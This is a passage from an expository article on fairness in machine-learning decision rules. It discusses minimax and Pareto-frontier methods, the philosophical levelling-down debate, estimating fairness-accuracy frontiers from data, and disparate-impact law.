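| Method | All patients | Average of the eight groups | Worst group | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
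| Ordinary training | 89.5 | 61.9 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Sampling every group equally | 79.4 | 77.5 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax | 76.2 | 78.3 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax, then adjusted towards equal accuracy | 72.4 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

The minimax classifier raised the worst group's accuracy from 19.0% to 72.6%, but overall accuracy fell by 13 points because the classifier raised more false alarms about patients who survived, and most patients did. The last row shows levelling down in real data. The adjustment narrowed the gap by almost six points, but the worst group gained nothing and the average group lost six points. The adjustment also requires knowing each patient's group, which here includes whether the patient will die.

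On photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, grouped by diagnosis, the worst group's squared-error loss fell from 1.38 under ordinary training to 0.56, while the average loss over all photographs rose from 0.31 to 0.49. The gains on census and credit data were small, often within the variation between repeated runs.

On the census data, an ordinary classifier predicted women's incomes with 92.3% accuracy and men's with 80.5%, so the minimax method treated men as the worst-off group and gave them more weight. But a group can have a low error rate because the classifier refuses almost all its members. Minimax methods protect the worst-off group only if the loss measures what matters to people, and accuracy often does not.

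Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, extended the approach to regression and to false positive and false negative rates. Their algorithms repeatedly call an ordinary learning algorithm and provably converge. In some of their data sets, minimax fairness was much better than equalising the groups' losses. They also allow the minimax requirement to be relaxed to improve overall accuracy, which helps when one group's outcomes are hard to predict under any classifier. Strict minimax would choose losses of 0.25 and 0.29 over losses of 0.10 and 0.30, although this raises the first group's loss by 0.15 and lowers the second's by only 0.01.

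### Letting a fairness measure set the group weights

A minimax method does not let the developer choose which fairness measure to improve. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) let the developer choose the measure, then use it to pick the fairest point on the group-loss frontier. Viviano and Bradic also pick the fairest point on a group frontier, but Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel work with training losses and use gradient methods that can handle large models and many groups.

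Their method, BADR, is a problem on two levels. On the lower level, a model minimises a weighted sum of the group losses, which keeps it on the frontier. On the upper level, the method adjusts the weights to make the resulting model fairer. Solving the lower problem afresh for every change of weights would be slow, so each round makes three small updates:

- the model moves a step towards the best one for the current weights;
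- an auxiliary variable updates its estimate of how the model's fairness would respond if the weights changed;
- the weights move a step in the direction that this estimate favours.

If each group's loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), as in logistic regression with standard regularisation, BADR provably approaches a point where no small change of weights improves fairness, though a very different set of weights could still be better. Tanji and colleagues report that BADR scored better on the chosen fairness measure than ordinary training, equal sampling and minimax training, with no loss of accuracy on new data.

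They also use the group frontier to criticise fairness penalties. In three samples of American employment records, they trained logistic regressions with an increasing penalty for treating similar people differently. The models moved well away from the group-loss frontier, so a different model would have had lower loss for both men and women. This is consistent with the earlier result that a penalised model is undominated when the goals are total error and the fairness score, because a model that is worse for both groups can still be the fairest available at its level of error.

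BADR can make a model only as fair as reweighting the groups allows. If group membership adds nothing to what the features already predict, a flexible model trained on enough data is the same whatever the weights, so BADR returns the ordinary model, however large the gap between the groups' selection rates.

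## Whether a rule that is worse for every group can be fairer

In the example with 100 loans, a lender that insisted on equal welfare took 18 from group A and gave nothing to group B. Critics think that a fairness constraint should not decide cases like this one. Their argument has three premises:

1. We should judge a fairness rule by what it does for the people it affects.
2. Fairness is not a good enough reason to prefer a rule that is worse for some group and better for none.
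3. Constrained optimisation sometimes selects such a rule.

The conclusion is limited to those cases. It does not apply to a constraint like demographic parity, which led to a rule on the group-welfare frontier in the same example.

Given the groups and a measure of welfare, the third premise can be checked by calculation. A lender that had to use one cut-off for everyone closed its gap by lending to nobody, and *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* proved that several fairness standards force a college off the Pareto frontier for almost every population of applicants. The other two premises are moral claims, and philosophers have disputed both.

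### Equal treatment as a limit on action

Some people value equality for reasons that have nothing to do with benefits. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes telic egalitarians, who believe that inequality is bad in itself and that an outcome improves when inequality shrinks, from deontic egalitarians, who aim for equality for some other moral reason, such as a right to equal shares. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when someone has acted wrongly. Suppose we are about to hand out resources in equal shares when a gust of wind scatters them unevenly. Telic egalitarians have a reason to redistribute them, but deontic egalitarians may not, since nobody acted wrongly.

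A deontic egalitarian can treat a parity constraint as a limit on what the lender may do, regardless of the results. Other moral limits work this way. Parfit cites the common belief that we ought not to kill one person as a means of saving many from a natural threat, even though more deaths would be a worse outcome. If equal treatment is a limit of this kind, the fact that another rule would give every group more is not an objection to it, just as the number of lives saved does not settle whether the killing is permissible.

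This reply defeats the first premise if such a limit exists, but it may not support the constraints in use. Perhaps the lender must not hold people to different standards because of their group. That limit supports a single cut-off, whereas parity usually requires two. Or perhaps the lender must avoid partiality, and unequal approval rates are only a sign that it may have failed to. Parfit notes that if we want equality only to avoid partiality, and a procedure that clearly aimed at equal shares has innocently failed, we have no reason to correct the result. Justifying a constraint on approval rates takes a stronger claim, that whatever the lender gives to some it must give equally to others. Even a deontic egalitarian who accepts that claim can reject levelling down. On one version of the view that Parfit describes, people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a special claim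 to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down.

The law can also forbid a policy regardless of its benefits. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. The Court based its ruling on whether the points were narrowly tailored to the university's interest in a diverse student body, and did not compare what each group gained. In 2023 it effectively ended the use of race in college admissions. A policy with racial cut-offs might therefore produce more graduates and more diversity than any lawful policy and still be illegal. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* argues that EU non-discrimination law, by contrast, aims at substantive equality and favours fairness measures that do not take existing inequalities as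 given. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) warn that regulators who try to define AI fairness, or to harmonise its many definitions, are unwittingly setting a trap. Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because a law that requires one parity standard will often rule out another.

Courts have good reason to hold a lender to a legal constraint even when the constraint selects a dominated rule, because the lender estimates the success probabilities, chooses the welfare measure and profits from the result. If it could ignore the constraint whenever its own figures showed a gain for every group, it would soon learn to produce such figures. An auditor can check approval rates much more easily than welfare claims. But this reason for enforcing the constraint does not make the resulting decisions any fairer. A legislature that is still choosing the constraint can and should ask how it would affect each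 group.

### The levelling-down objection

The second premise comes from an old dispute about equality. Telic egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself, so they must think that any end to inequality is in one way an improvement, however it happens. Parfit points out that, on this view, if we blinded everyone who can see, without giving their eyes to the blind, the world would be in one way better, although better for nobody. Many people find that impossible to believe. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection.

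According to the levelling-down objection, equality achieved by blinding people would not be good in any way. Almost all egalitarians can accept the weaker claim that blinding people would be terrible, because they care about other things besides equality. In the loan example without a cap, the original rule gave the groups 44 and 22, and demographic parity gave them 40 and 22. Someone who accepts the objection sees no gain in the narrower gap, not even one too small to justify the loss.

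Parfit's strong egalitarians believe that inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it is worse for no one. His moderate egalitarians believe that inequality is always bad, but that the benefits to the better-off outweigh its badness when no one is worse off.

| Outcome | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 100 | 100 |
| Some gain, nobody loses | 100 | 200 |
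| Some gain, others lose | 70 | 200 |

Moderates prefer the second outcome to the first, but they may still think the third worse than the first, even though the third has a much higher total. Parfit defends them against the charge that their concern for equality is trivial. When nobody loses, inequality can grow only if the better-off gain, so a large loss of equality always comes with a large benefit. Moderate egalitarians can accept that a rule that is worse for every group is fairer and still think it the wrong rule to adopt. This is compatible with the argument against constraints, which requires only that such fairness is not a sufficient reason to adopt a rule.

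Parfit's defence works less well for classifiers, because most fairness measures compare rates rather than welfare. If A's middle band had a success probability of 0.51 instead of 0.6, each loan would be worth only 0.02 to the borrower on average. Refusing all 20 people would make A lose 0.4 in total and would close a gap of 20 percentage points in approvals. Someone who thinks equal approval rates are important in themselves could reasonably consider that well worth the loss. The critic can answer that an equal share of loans worth so little is itself worth little.

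In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair. Critics find this conclusion absurd. Temkin would not blind anybody, since "Equality is not all that matters," he writes. "But it matters some." In his view, the objection gets its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one outcome can be better or worse than another, even in a single respect, only if it is better or worse for somebody. He thinks the Slogan also underlies economists' belief that it is wrong to pass up a change that helps some people and hurts nobody.

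He offers two counterexamples. In the first, saints and sinners receive the afterlives they deserve, and then the sinners' afterlives improve until they are better than the saints', with no one made worse off. Most people think this change is bad in at least one respect. The second comes from Parfit's work on future generations. A generation can have children now and use up its resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Children conceived later would be different people, so those born under the wasteful policy would not exist if their parents had waited. The wasteful policy is therefore worse for no one, but it still seems the worse policy.

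The philosopher John Broome replied that the saints are worse off after all, because suffering an injustice is bad for you. Temkin answers that the saints may never learn of the sinners' good fortune, or may be glad of it. He also imagines a world that contains only sinners, who fare as well as saints should. This world seems unjust to Temkin, although the injustice could harm nobody in it. Broome sees no injustice there, since he believes desert determines only how people should fare relative to one another.

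Parfit partly agrees with Temkin about the Slogan, but he does not think that the levelling-down objection depends on it. He finds the objection more convincing than the principle, and concludes that it has great force but is not decisive. Their disagreement matters for the second premise. Temkin's counterexamples, such as the saints and sinners, undermine the reasoning of people who reject levelling down because they believe that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. They do not affect people who reject it because blinding the sighted seems to them in no way good. Temkin would call that an insistent denial rather than an argument, but egalitarians also rest their case on a judgement that certain inequalities are unfair. Parfit (2012) later denied that moderates escape the objection by agreeing that levelling down is always worse overall. He argued that a moral theory can also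 be implausible in what it counts as making an outcome better.

People who accept the objection can still favour the worse-off. On what Parfit calls the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off. He compares this with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would even if no one were lower down. Someone who holds this view sees nothing good in levelling down. A lender that adopts it can maximise the priority-weighted score from the discussion of other ideas of fairness. That score rises whenever either group gains, so the lender never chooses a rule when another available rule would be better for one group and worse for neither.

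The Priority View is also hard to reconcile with the Slogan. Temkin reports an argument by the philosopher Ingmar Persson that if outcomes improve only to the extent that people benefit, the same benefit should improve them equally whoever receives it. Prioritarians deny this. They can still make the levelling-down objection as a direct judgement, but they cannot defend it by claiming that only benefits to people count.

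### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

In 2001, the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell defended the second premise more formally. They proved that any method of assessing policies that gives weight to something besides people's welfare will sometimes rank a policy higher even though it makes everyone worse off.

1. If the method gives weight to something else, there must be two policies, X and Y, that give each person the same welfare and that the method nevertheless ranks differently. Say it prefers X because approval rates are equal under X and unequal under Y.
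2. Add a small sum of money for everybody to policy Y. Everyone is now better off under Y than under X.
3. If the method responds smoothly to money, a small enough sum will not reverse its ranking. It still prefers X, which is worse for everyone.

The theorem covers anyone who values equal approval rates or equal error rates for their own sake. It does not cover people who care about the gap in welfare, because their assessments depend only on welfare. Strong egalitarians about welfare still violate the Pareto principle, while moderate ones respect it.

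One answer is to give up smoothness and use fairness only to choose among undominated policies, as Viviano and Bradic do. The drawback is that a tiny gain for everyone can then outweigh a large difference in fairness.

Others can accept the result but deny that it counts against their view. The sum in the second step may have to be very small, so the theorem does not show that anyone must accept a large loss for the sake of fairness. And anyone who gives fairness a weight of its own has already agreed to give up some welfare for it. The theorem makes that sacrifice explicit, but calling it irrational assumes that only welfare matters, which is the point in dispute.

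Defenders of the Pareto principle can strengthen their position by counting everything people want as part of their welfare, including their wish to live in a fair society. If everyone then prefers Y despite its unfairness, it is hard to see on whose behalf one could insist on X. But people want many things that do them no good. Parfit imagines a traveller who meets a sick stranger, hopes the stranger will be cured, and then forgets about it. The stranger's recovery fulfils the traveller's wish without making the traveller's life better. Similarly, applicants from A might vote for parity because they think it right, and be worse off as a result.

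### When only more errors will narrow the gap

The available information determines whether a designer ever has to choose between fairness and the good of every group. Liang and colleagues study this question using group errors, the average loss that a rule causes to each group's members. They consider every designer who prefers a rule that lowers both groups' errors and narrows the gap between them. Some of these designers want the fewest errors in total, some care about the worse-off group, and some put the smallest gap first.

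They call an algorithm's inputs group-balanced if the rule that is best for each group gives that group a lower error than the other group. They call the inputs group-skewed if one group's error is no higher than the other's even under the rule that is best for the other group.

In one example of skewed inputs, a test with two possible results correctly classifies 18 of every 24 people in the Red group and 16 of every 24 in the Blue group. The best rule for both groups is to follow the test, which gives error rates of 25% for Red and 33% for Blue. If the designer cannot use group membership, the only way to narrow the gap between these error rates is to rely on the test less.

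| Rule | Error in Red | Error in Blue | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 25% | 33.3% | 8.3 |
| Follow the test half the time, otherwise toss a coin | 37.5% | 41.7% | 4.2 |
| Always toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

None of these rules beats another on all three counts. A designer who prioritizes the smallest gap will choose the coin, although it doubles the errors in Red and raises them by 50% in Blue.

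Liang and colleagues suggest how often borrowers change address as an example of a balanced input. High-income people may move for better jobs and low-income people because of evictions, so frequent moves could be a sign of repayment in the first group and of default in the second. Suppose half of each group moves often. Among high-income borrowers, 80% of the frequent movers and 40% of the others repay. Among low-income borrowers, 20% of the frequent movers and 70% of the others repay.

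| Rule | Error, high income | Error, low income |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only frequent movers (best for high income) | 30% | 75% |
| Approve everyone | 40% | 55% |
| Approve all the others and three-quarters of frequent movers | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Approve only the others (best for low income) | 70% | 25% |
| Toss a coin for everyone | 50% | 50% |

The coin closes the gap here too, but so does the rule in the third row, which makes fewer errors in both groups. The theorem shows that such a rule always exists when inputs are balanced. The gap changes sign between the rule that is best for one group and the rule that is best for the other, so the errors are equal at some point on the ordinary Pareto frontier. A designer can reach that point by accepting more errors in one group to reduce errors in the other. So if a rule narrows the gap by raising both groups' errors, there is another rule with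 lower errors and a gap at least as small.

If the algorithm may use group membership, the designer can set each group's error separately, so both groups can have their lowest possible error at once. In the income example these errors are 30% and 25%, both well below the 47.5% at which the errors were equal. In the test example they are still 25% and 33.3%, but the designer can now close the gap by raising Red's error to 33.3% and leaving Blue's unchanged, instead of raising both to 50%. Along this frontier, the higher-error group always has its lowest possible error, so the only way to narrow the gap is to level down by raising the other group's error.

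Liang and colleagues also consider a designer who can restrict an algorithm's inputs while someone else sets the algorithm to be as accurate as possible. Banning group membership as an input is worse for every designer in their class exactly when the other inputs are group-balanced. If group membership is allowed, completely banning any other input relevant to the decisions is also worse for all of them. If group membership is forbidden, some designers may do best to ban an informative input altogether. University admissions tests may be such an input, since they predict college grades for all the relevant groups but more accurately for some than for others.

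Liang and colleagues do not say which designers are right. They mention an experiment on dividing payoffs in which 31% of participants sometimes chose an allocation that was more equal but worse for everyone, so such preferences are not rare. But a rule is not fair just because it is best by somebody's preferences. The designer faces the moral question only when the inputs are skewed, and it is still unresolved, as Parfit and Temkin left it. The most useful response to skewed inputs is often to collect better information about the group for which the algorithm is less accurate.

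### Levelling down in machine learning

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that the field has adopted strict egalitarianism by default, without examining the moral question. Most researchers define fairness as a smaller gap between groups with as little loss of accuracy as possible. A method can meet that definition by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-served group down to the level of the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this levelling down in tests with two fairness toolkits, software packages developers use to adjust their models.

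Suppose a cancer screening system finds 90 out of 100 cancers in one group and 70 out of 100 in another. A developer can equalise the rates by lowering the first to 70. The system then misses 20 more cancers in the first group, and nobody in the second group benefits.

Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that levelling down might sometimes be justified, and look for justifications in philosophy and equality law. They conclude that the field does not do the measurement, reporting or analysis that a justification would require. Their conclusion puts the burden of proof on whoever imposes the constraint, which seems right even if one shares Temkin's view of equality. A developer who thinks a smaller gap between groups is worth some missed cancers should at least have to report the number missed as a result.

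One proposal, called levelling up, replaces equal rates with minimum rates. For example, a hospital might have to find at least 85% of cancers in every group. It would then have to improve screening for any group below that rate and would have no reason to worsen screening for the others.

A minimum rate protects people only if raising that rate is good for them. In the loan example, suppose the lender must approve at least 85% of the people in each group who would repay. Group A already meets this minimum. To raise B's rate from 78% to 85%, the lender has to make about 15.5 loans in B's bottom band, and about 12 of those borrowers will default. If a default hurts a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps, B's welfare falls from 22 to 12.7. Cancer screening is different because a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed cancer.

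### Whose average and whose welfare

The third premise relies on group averages, and a rule that is worse on average for every group need not be worse for every person. In the test example, people whom the test gets wrong and the coin gets right are better off with the coin. The Pareto principle, as economists usually state it, concerns individuals, so it does not rule out the coin. Critics of constraints need a principle about groups, which is harder to defend.

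Their best defence is to ask what people would choose if they knew their group but not their own place in it. Everyone in Red and Blue would choose the test. This defence is persuasive when nobody can tell whom the test will get wrong, but less so when people know their place in the group, as A's safest applicants do when the lender refuses them. Favier and Calders object to cherry-picking for a similar reason, since a group's average can look acceptable while the rule passes over its strongest members for weaker ones.

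Whether one rule dominates another can also depend on which groups are compared. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and 80 of each are white and 20 black. A new rule leaves every white applicant better off by 2 units and every black applicant worse off by 3. Men and women both gain 1 on average, so the new rule dominates the old one when the groups are men and women, but not when they are white and black applicants. *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* (Champion, 2025) cites work by Kearns and colleagues on "fairness gerrymandering", in which a constraint seems to secure fairness for one subgroup at the expense of another. A Pareto comparison can hide subgroup losses in the same way, so a claim that a constrained rule is dominated needs checking against subgroups too.

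The decision-maker often decides what counts as welfare. The measures used so far count loans or their average financial value. Mittelstadt and colleagues point to other harms, such as stigma, loss of solidarity and unequal concern, and counting these can change the result of a comparison. The original lending rule dominated demographic parity, with B at 22 under both. If a 20-point gap in approvals lowered the welfare of each of B's 100 members by just 0.01 through lost self-respect, B would have 21 under the original rule, and the parity rule would no longer be dominated. The lender has little ability to measure this harm and some interest in leaving it out. But the 20 people in A whom the parity rule refuses may also feel insulted, and it is unclear whether members of B would feel wronged by a gap that comes from honest predictions.

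Defenders of parity should not take this too far. Temkin points out that if injustice counts as harm to its victims whatever they feel, the Slogan can still be true, but nobody can use it against any ideal, because anyone who holds that ideal can say that violating it harms someone. If every departure from parity counted as a harm in this way, no one could ever show that a constrained rule is dominated, and the third premise would be false by definition. The measure of welfare has to include the harms of unequal treatment that people actually suffer, and someone has to find out how large they are.

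### Values in the choice of method

Developers also make moral choices when they decide how to search for a rule. Champion, a philosopher of science, distinguishes biased searches, which build priorities among the goals into the optimisation, from unbiased ones, which look for undominated rules without such priorities. "Biased" here does not mean prejudiced. Constrained training, weighted sums and the Chebyshev method are biased, while the multi-gradient method of Liu and Vicente is unbiased. Champion argues that both kinds reliably find Pareto-optimal rules, so developers have to choose between them on other values. A biased search is efficient when the developer wants one rule and knows the priorities in advance. An unbiased search maps the whole frontier more efficiently, gives finer control over the final compromise and is easier to update when new data arrive.

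This argument for constraints is stronger than their critics usually admit, but Champion overstates how reliable the searches are. In Liu and Vicente's comparison, for example, each method did better in some parts of the frontier, but most of the constrained method's classifiers were dominated. A developer who trains a single constrained model has no frontier to compare it with and may never learn whether it is dominated.

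Champion also suggests a reason to care about Pareto optimality that does not depend on adding up benefits. The philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe the people they decide about proper consideration of the evidence. If a lender uses a method that makes errors it could have avoided without setting back any other goal, a creditworthy applicant it refuses can complain that it did not give their case due consideration. The complaint is about how the lender treated that applicant, so a deontic egalitarian can make it too. Someone who rejects the first premise and thinks of fairness as a limit on action may therefore still have grounds to object to a dominated rule.

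Due consideration does not determine which undominated rule to choose. For decision-makers who cannot state their priorities, Champion discusses a proposal to look for a "knee", a point on the frontier beyond which a small further gain on one goal requires a large loss on another. A knee shows where further gains in fairness start to require much larger losses, but not whether the gains up to that point justified the losses. Some frontiers have no knee. The lender's frontier between its original rule and full parity is a straight line, so its shape gives no reason to stop at one point rather than another.

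## Finding a frontier from limited data

The lender in the loan example can draw its exact frontier because the table gives everyone's success probability. A real lender has only past records and a few dozen trained models. It can plot only the models it has tried, measured on the people in its sample, and this curve can be worse or better than the true frontier.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose *FairPOT*, a method that adjusts the risk scores of only part of the disadvantaged group. As is usual, they delete the dominated points, call the rest the Pareto frontier, and compare it with the undominated results of other methods. A frontier found this way is too pessimistic to the extent that nobody has tried the best models.

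A frontier estimated from limited data is too optimistic because some models score well by luck. Suppose a lender tests 100 models on 1,000 past applicants, and every model is right 80% of the time in the long run. Chance moves each measured accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best would score about 83%, and the lender would put that model on its frontier. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of models tested.

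The measured fairness gap is noisier than measured accuracy because it depends on the smaller group. If a sample has 900 people from A and 100 from B, a model that approves half of each group in the population will show a gap of about four percentage points on average. The fair end of a plotted frontier therefore tends to include many models whose gap is, by chance, smaller in the sample than in the population.

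The remedy is to pick the models on one part of the data and measure them on another. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, credit Auerbach and colleagues with a test that splits the sample this way to check whether a given algorithm has a better alternative. The second measurement is valid only if nobody picks the models again after seeing it.

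### One model, one family, every rule

Suppose the lender's model can identify the top band but cannot distinguish the middle band from the bottom one. It assigns A's other 50 applicants a success probability of 0.36 and B's other 80 a success probability of 0.35, which are the correct averages. The best rule with this model approves only the top band and earns 56, with a gap of 0.30. To reach parity, the lender has to approve 30 of B's other 80 at random, losing 0.3 on each, so it earns 47. Parity therefore seems to cost 9, but with full information it costs 4 and leaves the lender earning 62.

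The lender could therefore report very different prices for parity, depending on which rules it searched.

| Frontier | Rules it covers | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model | Everything the lender can do with that model's scores by moving cut-offs or drawing lots | Is the lender using this model well? |
| A model family | Every model of one design, however the lender trains it | Would retraining the same kind of model help? |
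| All rules | Everything anyone could compute from the recorded features | Could any model do better without new information? |

Finding one better rule, from whichever frontier, shows that a decision rule can be improved, but proving that no better rule exists requires an upper limit on how well any rule can perform. The threshold theorems and the outer frontier of Wilms and Heitz supply that limit when the success probabilities are known. With real data, the limit has to be estimated.

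### Limits set by the data and by the model

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, separate two reasons why a fair classifier may perform badly. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the data, which limit the accuracy any classifier can reach at a given level of fairness. Epistemic discrimination is the gap between a particular classifier's accuracy and that limit, and comes from the developer's choices. In the loan example, the lender loses 4 under parity because of the data and another 15 because of the coarse model.

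Wang and colleagues find the cap without searching through classifiers. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, accuracy and the usual fairness gaps depend on only eight numbers: the chance of a yes and the chance of a no for repayers and defaulters in each group. Maximising accuracy over these numbers is easy, but it is harder to work out which sets of them a classifier could produce, since a classifier uses only the features. If the features carried no information about group or repayment, for example, repayers and defaulters in both groups would all have the same chance of a yes.

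Predictions cannot be more informative about group and outcome than the features that produced them. This condition comes from the statistician David Blackwell's work in the 1950s on comparing experiments. Wang and colleagues express it as an infinite list of inequalities and use only those that affect the result.

1. Find the eight numbers that give the highest accuracy while meeting the fairness limits and the inequalities collected so far.
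2. Search for the inequality that these numbers violate most.
3. Add it to the collection and start again, stopping when the search finds no violation or the rounds run out.

Each round only removes possibilities, so the calculated accuracy never drops below the true cap, apart from estimation error. Any trained classifier's accuracy is at or below the cap, so the true frontier lies between the classifier's accuracy and the calculated one. The inequalities account for nearly all of the reduction in the calculated accuracy. Without them, the calculation put the best accuracy close to 100% at every level of slack.

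On census and COMPAS records, the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues and a newer post-processing method came close to the cap. One survey had already counted nearly 400 fairness methods, and Wang and colleagues conclude that new ones have little left to gain on such data. But to remove sampling error, they trained each classifier on the whole data set and tested it on people drawn from the same data. Their result shows what the methods can do when data are plentiful, and a developer with a small sample may fall well short of it.

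They then erased some of the data at random and filled each blank with the feature's most common value. Each feature had a 10% chance of being erased for men in the census records and white defendants in COMPAS, and a 10%, 50% or 70% chance for women and black defendants. As more data was erased, the cap fell, and so did the performance of the reductions approach. A developer in this position would do better to collect the missing information than to try another training method.

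### A frontier for one network design

Methods using a particular network design have sometimes beaten the estimated frontier for that design. In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) attribute this to earlier researchers drawing the curve by taking a trained network and flipping some of its decisions at random. Moving the cut-offs usually does better than random flipping, so the curve was too low.

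Chai and colleagues work instead with the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of defaulters refused) in each group. For every level of slack, they look for the values of these four rates that give the highest accuracy. Overall accuracy may not exceed that of the ordinarily trained network, and no group's accuracy may exceed the best that the design achieves for that group, whether trained on that group alone or on everybody.

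On census records, COMPAS and photographs of celebrities, the frontier for equalized odds was almost flat, while the frontier for demographic parity fell noticeably as the slack shrank. Chai and colleagues take the flat curve as evidence that equalized odds does not inherently reduce accuracy.

The loan example shows why this does not follow. The lender's original rule is right about 81% of A and 76% of B. A true positive rate of about 0.92 and a true negative rate of about 0.62 in both groups would give the same two accuracies, so by this calculation equalized odds would not reduce accuracy. But the lender cannot reach those rates in B, where its information lets it approve at most 82% of repayers at the implied false positive rate of 0.38. The most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds is right 76.4% of the time overall, compared with 78.5% for the original rule.

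The caps restrict accuracy but do not account for how well the scores separate repayers from defaulters, so the curve can be unattainable. It is still useful as an upper bound, because no method should exceed it except by luck. A gap between a bank's model and the curve does not prove that the bank could have done better.

Chai and colleagues also map the conflict between the two standards, and find that it fades as the developer accepts lower accuracy.

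### Estimating from soft labels

Sharma and colleagues estimate the frontier of all rules from much less information. They need each person's group and a soft label, which is that person's probability of success, but no features. Approving someone with a soft label of 0.9 has a 10% chance of being a mistake, and refusing them has a 90% chance. Adding up the chance of a mistake for each of the lender's 200 applicants gives 43 expected errors under the original rule and 47 under the parity cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.3.

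They set the cut-offs on one part of the sample and measure error and unfairness on the other, so that luck in the first part does not make the results look better than they are. They also bound the bias in the estimated cut-offs. With 1,000 people in the first part and a penalty weight of 0.05 on the selection gap, the bound is about 0.003 for a group that makes up half the population and about 0.06 for a group that makes up a tenth. These are worst cases, but again the frontier is least certain for the smaller group.

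In tests on census records, with soft labels from a logistic regression, the estimated frontier had lower error than every competing method at the same level of unfairness. A correct frontier should do this, but a mistaken one could too. If the lender's model gave B's middle band a repayment probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6, the method would estimate 6 defaults among those 30 people instead of 12, and the frontier would show lower error than any rule could achieve. A coarse model causes the opposite error, because the estimate then shows only what rules based on that model can achieve. The method does not need features, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the soft labels.

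### Testing whether a better algorithm exists

A regulator who suspects that a bank is using a dominated rule needs to know whether sampling error could explain the rule's distance from the frontier. Liu and Molinari (2024) developed a test for this in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. They use the framework of Liang and colleagues, which compares algorithms on each group's error and on the gap between the two.

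The rule from the earlier example, which follows a test half the time and otherwise tosses a coin, has error rates of 37.5% in the Red group and 41.7% in the Blue group. On a plot of Red's error against Blue's, the pairs of errors that would improve on this rule form one region, and the pairs that some algorithm can achieve form another. If a better algorithm exists, the two regions overlap and no straight line can separate them. Otherwise, the rule is on the frontier, and the regions only touch, with a straight line fitting between them.

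Liu and Molinari estimate the reachable region by finding the lowest weighted error for many different weightings of the two groups, then measure how close any line comes to separating the regions. If the overlap is larger than chance would usually produce, they conclude that a better algorithm exists. Otherwise, they presume that the rule is on the frontier. With little data, the test will seldom find a better algorithm even if one exists, so a bank cannot treat a negative result as proof that it has the best rule.

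Whether a rule is on the frontier also depends on which inputs the algorithm may use. The half-coin rule is on the frontier if the algorithm may not use group membership, but not if it may. The same statistical tools can test whether the inputs are group-balanced. If they are, banning the use of group membership makes every designer worse off.

In a 2025 revision of their paper, Liu and Molinari applied the method to algorithms that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. They found alternatives on the frontier that were both fairer and more accurate. The existing algorithms were therefore dominated, and the hospitals could have made them somewhat fairer without losing accuracy.

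This helps to explain why published estimates of the trade-off differ so much. Liu and Vicente almost removed the selection gap in census data with a loss of about 1.5% of accuracy, while demographic parity reduced the lender's profit by 30% in Hardt and colleagues' study. Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022) reports that techniques for making predictions of hospital deaths, long stays and readmissions fairer can also make them worse. The figures vary with the fairness standard, the measure of performance and the quality of the starting model, so an estimate from one setting is a poor guide to another.

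### When the outcomes are missing

All these methods require data on people's outcomes, but a lender observes outcomes only for the people it approved. The 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues extends the frontier to such data in two ways.

The cautious method assumes nothing about how the people the lender refused would have done. It checks whether the current algorithm could be on the frontier under any possible set of outcomes for them. If it could not, Liu and colleagues can construct a single alternative that is better under every possible set. Suppose a lender has approved everyone in A and the top two bands in B, and its records show that 80% of the 30 people in A's bottom band default. If it stops lending to that band, it makes 18 fewer mistakes in A and no more in B, however B's refused applicants would have done, and the selection gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.20. The construction covers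 the case where accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal selection rates.

The other way assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, the approved and the refused would have repaid equally often. The lender can then use the approved applicants' repayment records to estimate how the refused would have repaid, giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble many refused ones. This requires that applicants with every combination of recorded features had some chance of approval. A lender that has never approved anyone in the bottom band has no repayment records for that band, so it would have to make some experimental loans or use the cautious method. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its software and applications are still in preparation.

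### Less discriminatory alternatives in law

Courts already consider a question about frontiers in disparate-impact cases, though they don't use the word "frontier". Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even without intent to discriminate. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes the three steps of such a case.

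1. The person suing shows that the practice has unequal effects, usually with selection rates and often with the four-fifths rule.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing shows that the employer could have met the same need with a less discriminatory alternative, without undue hardship.

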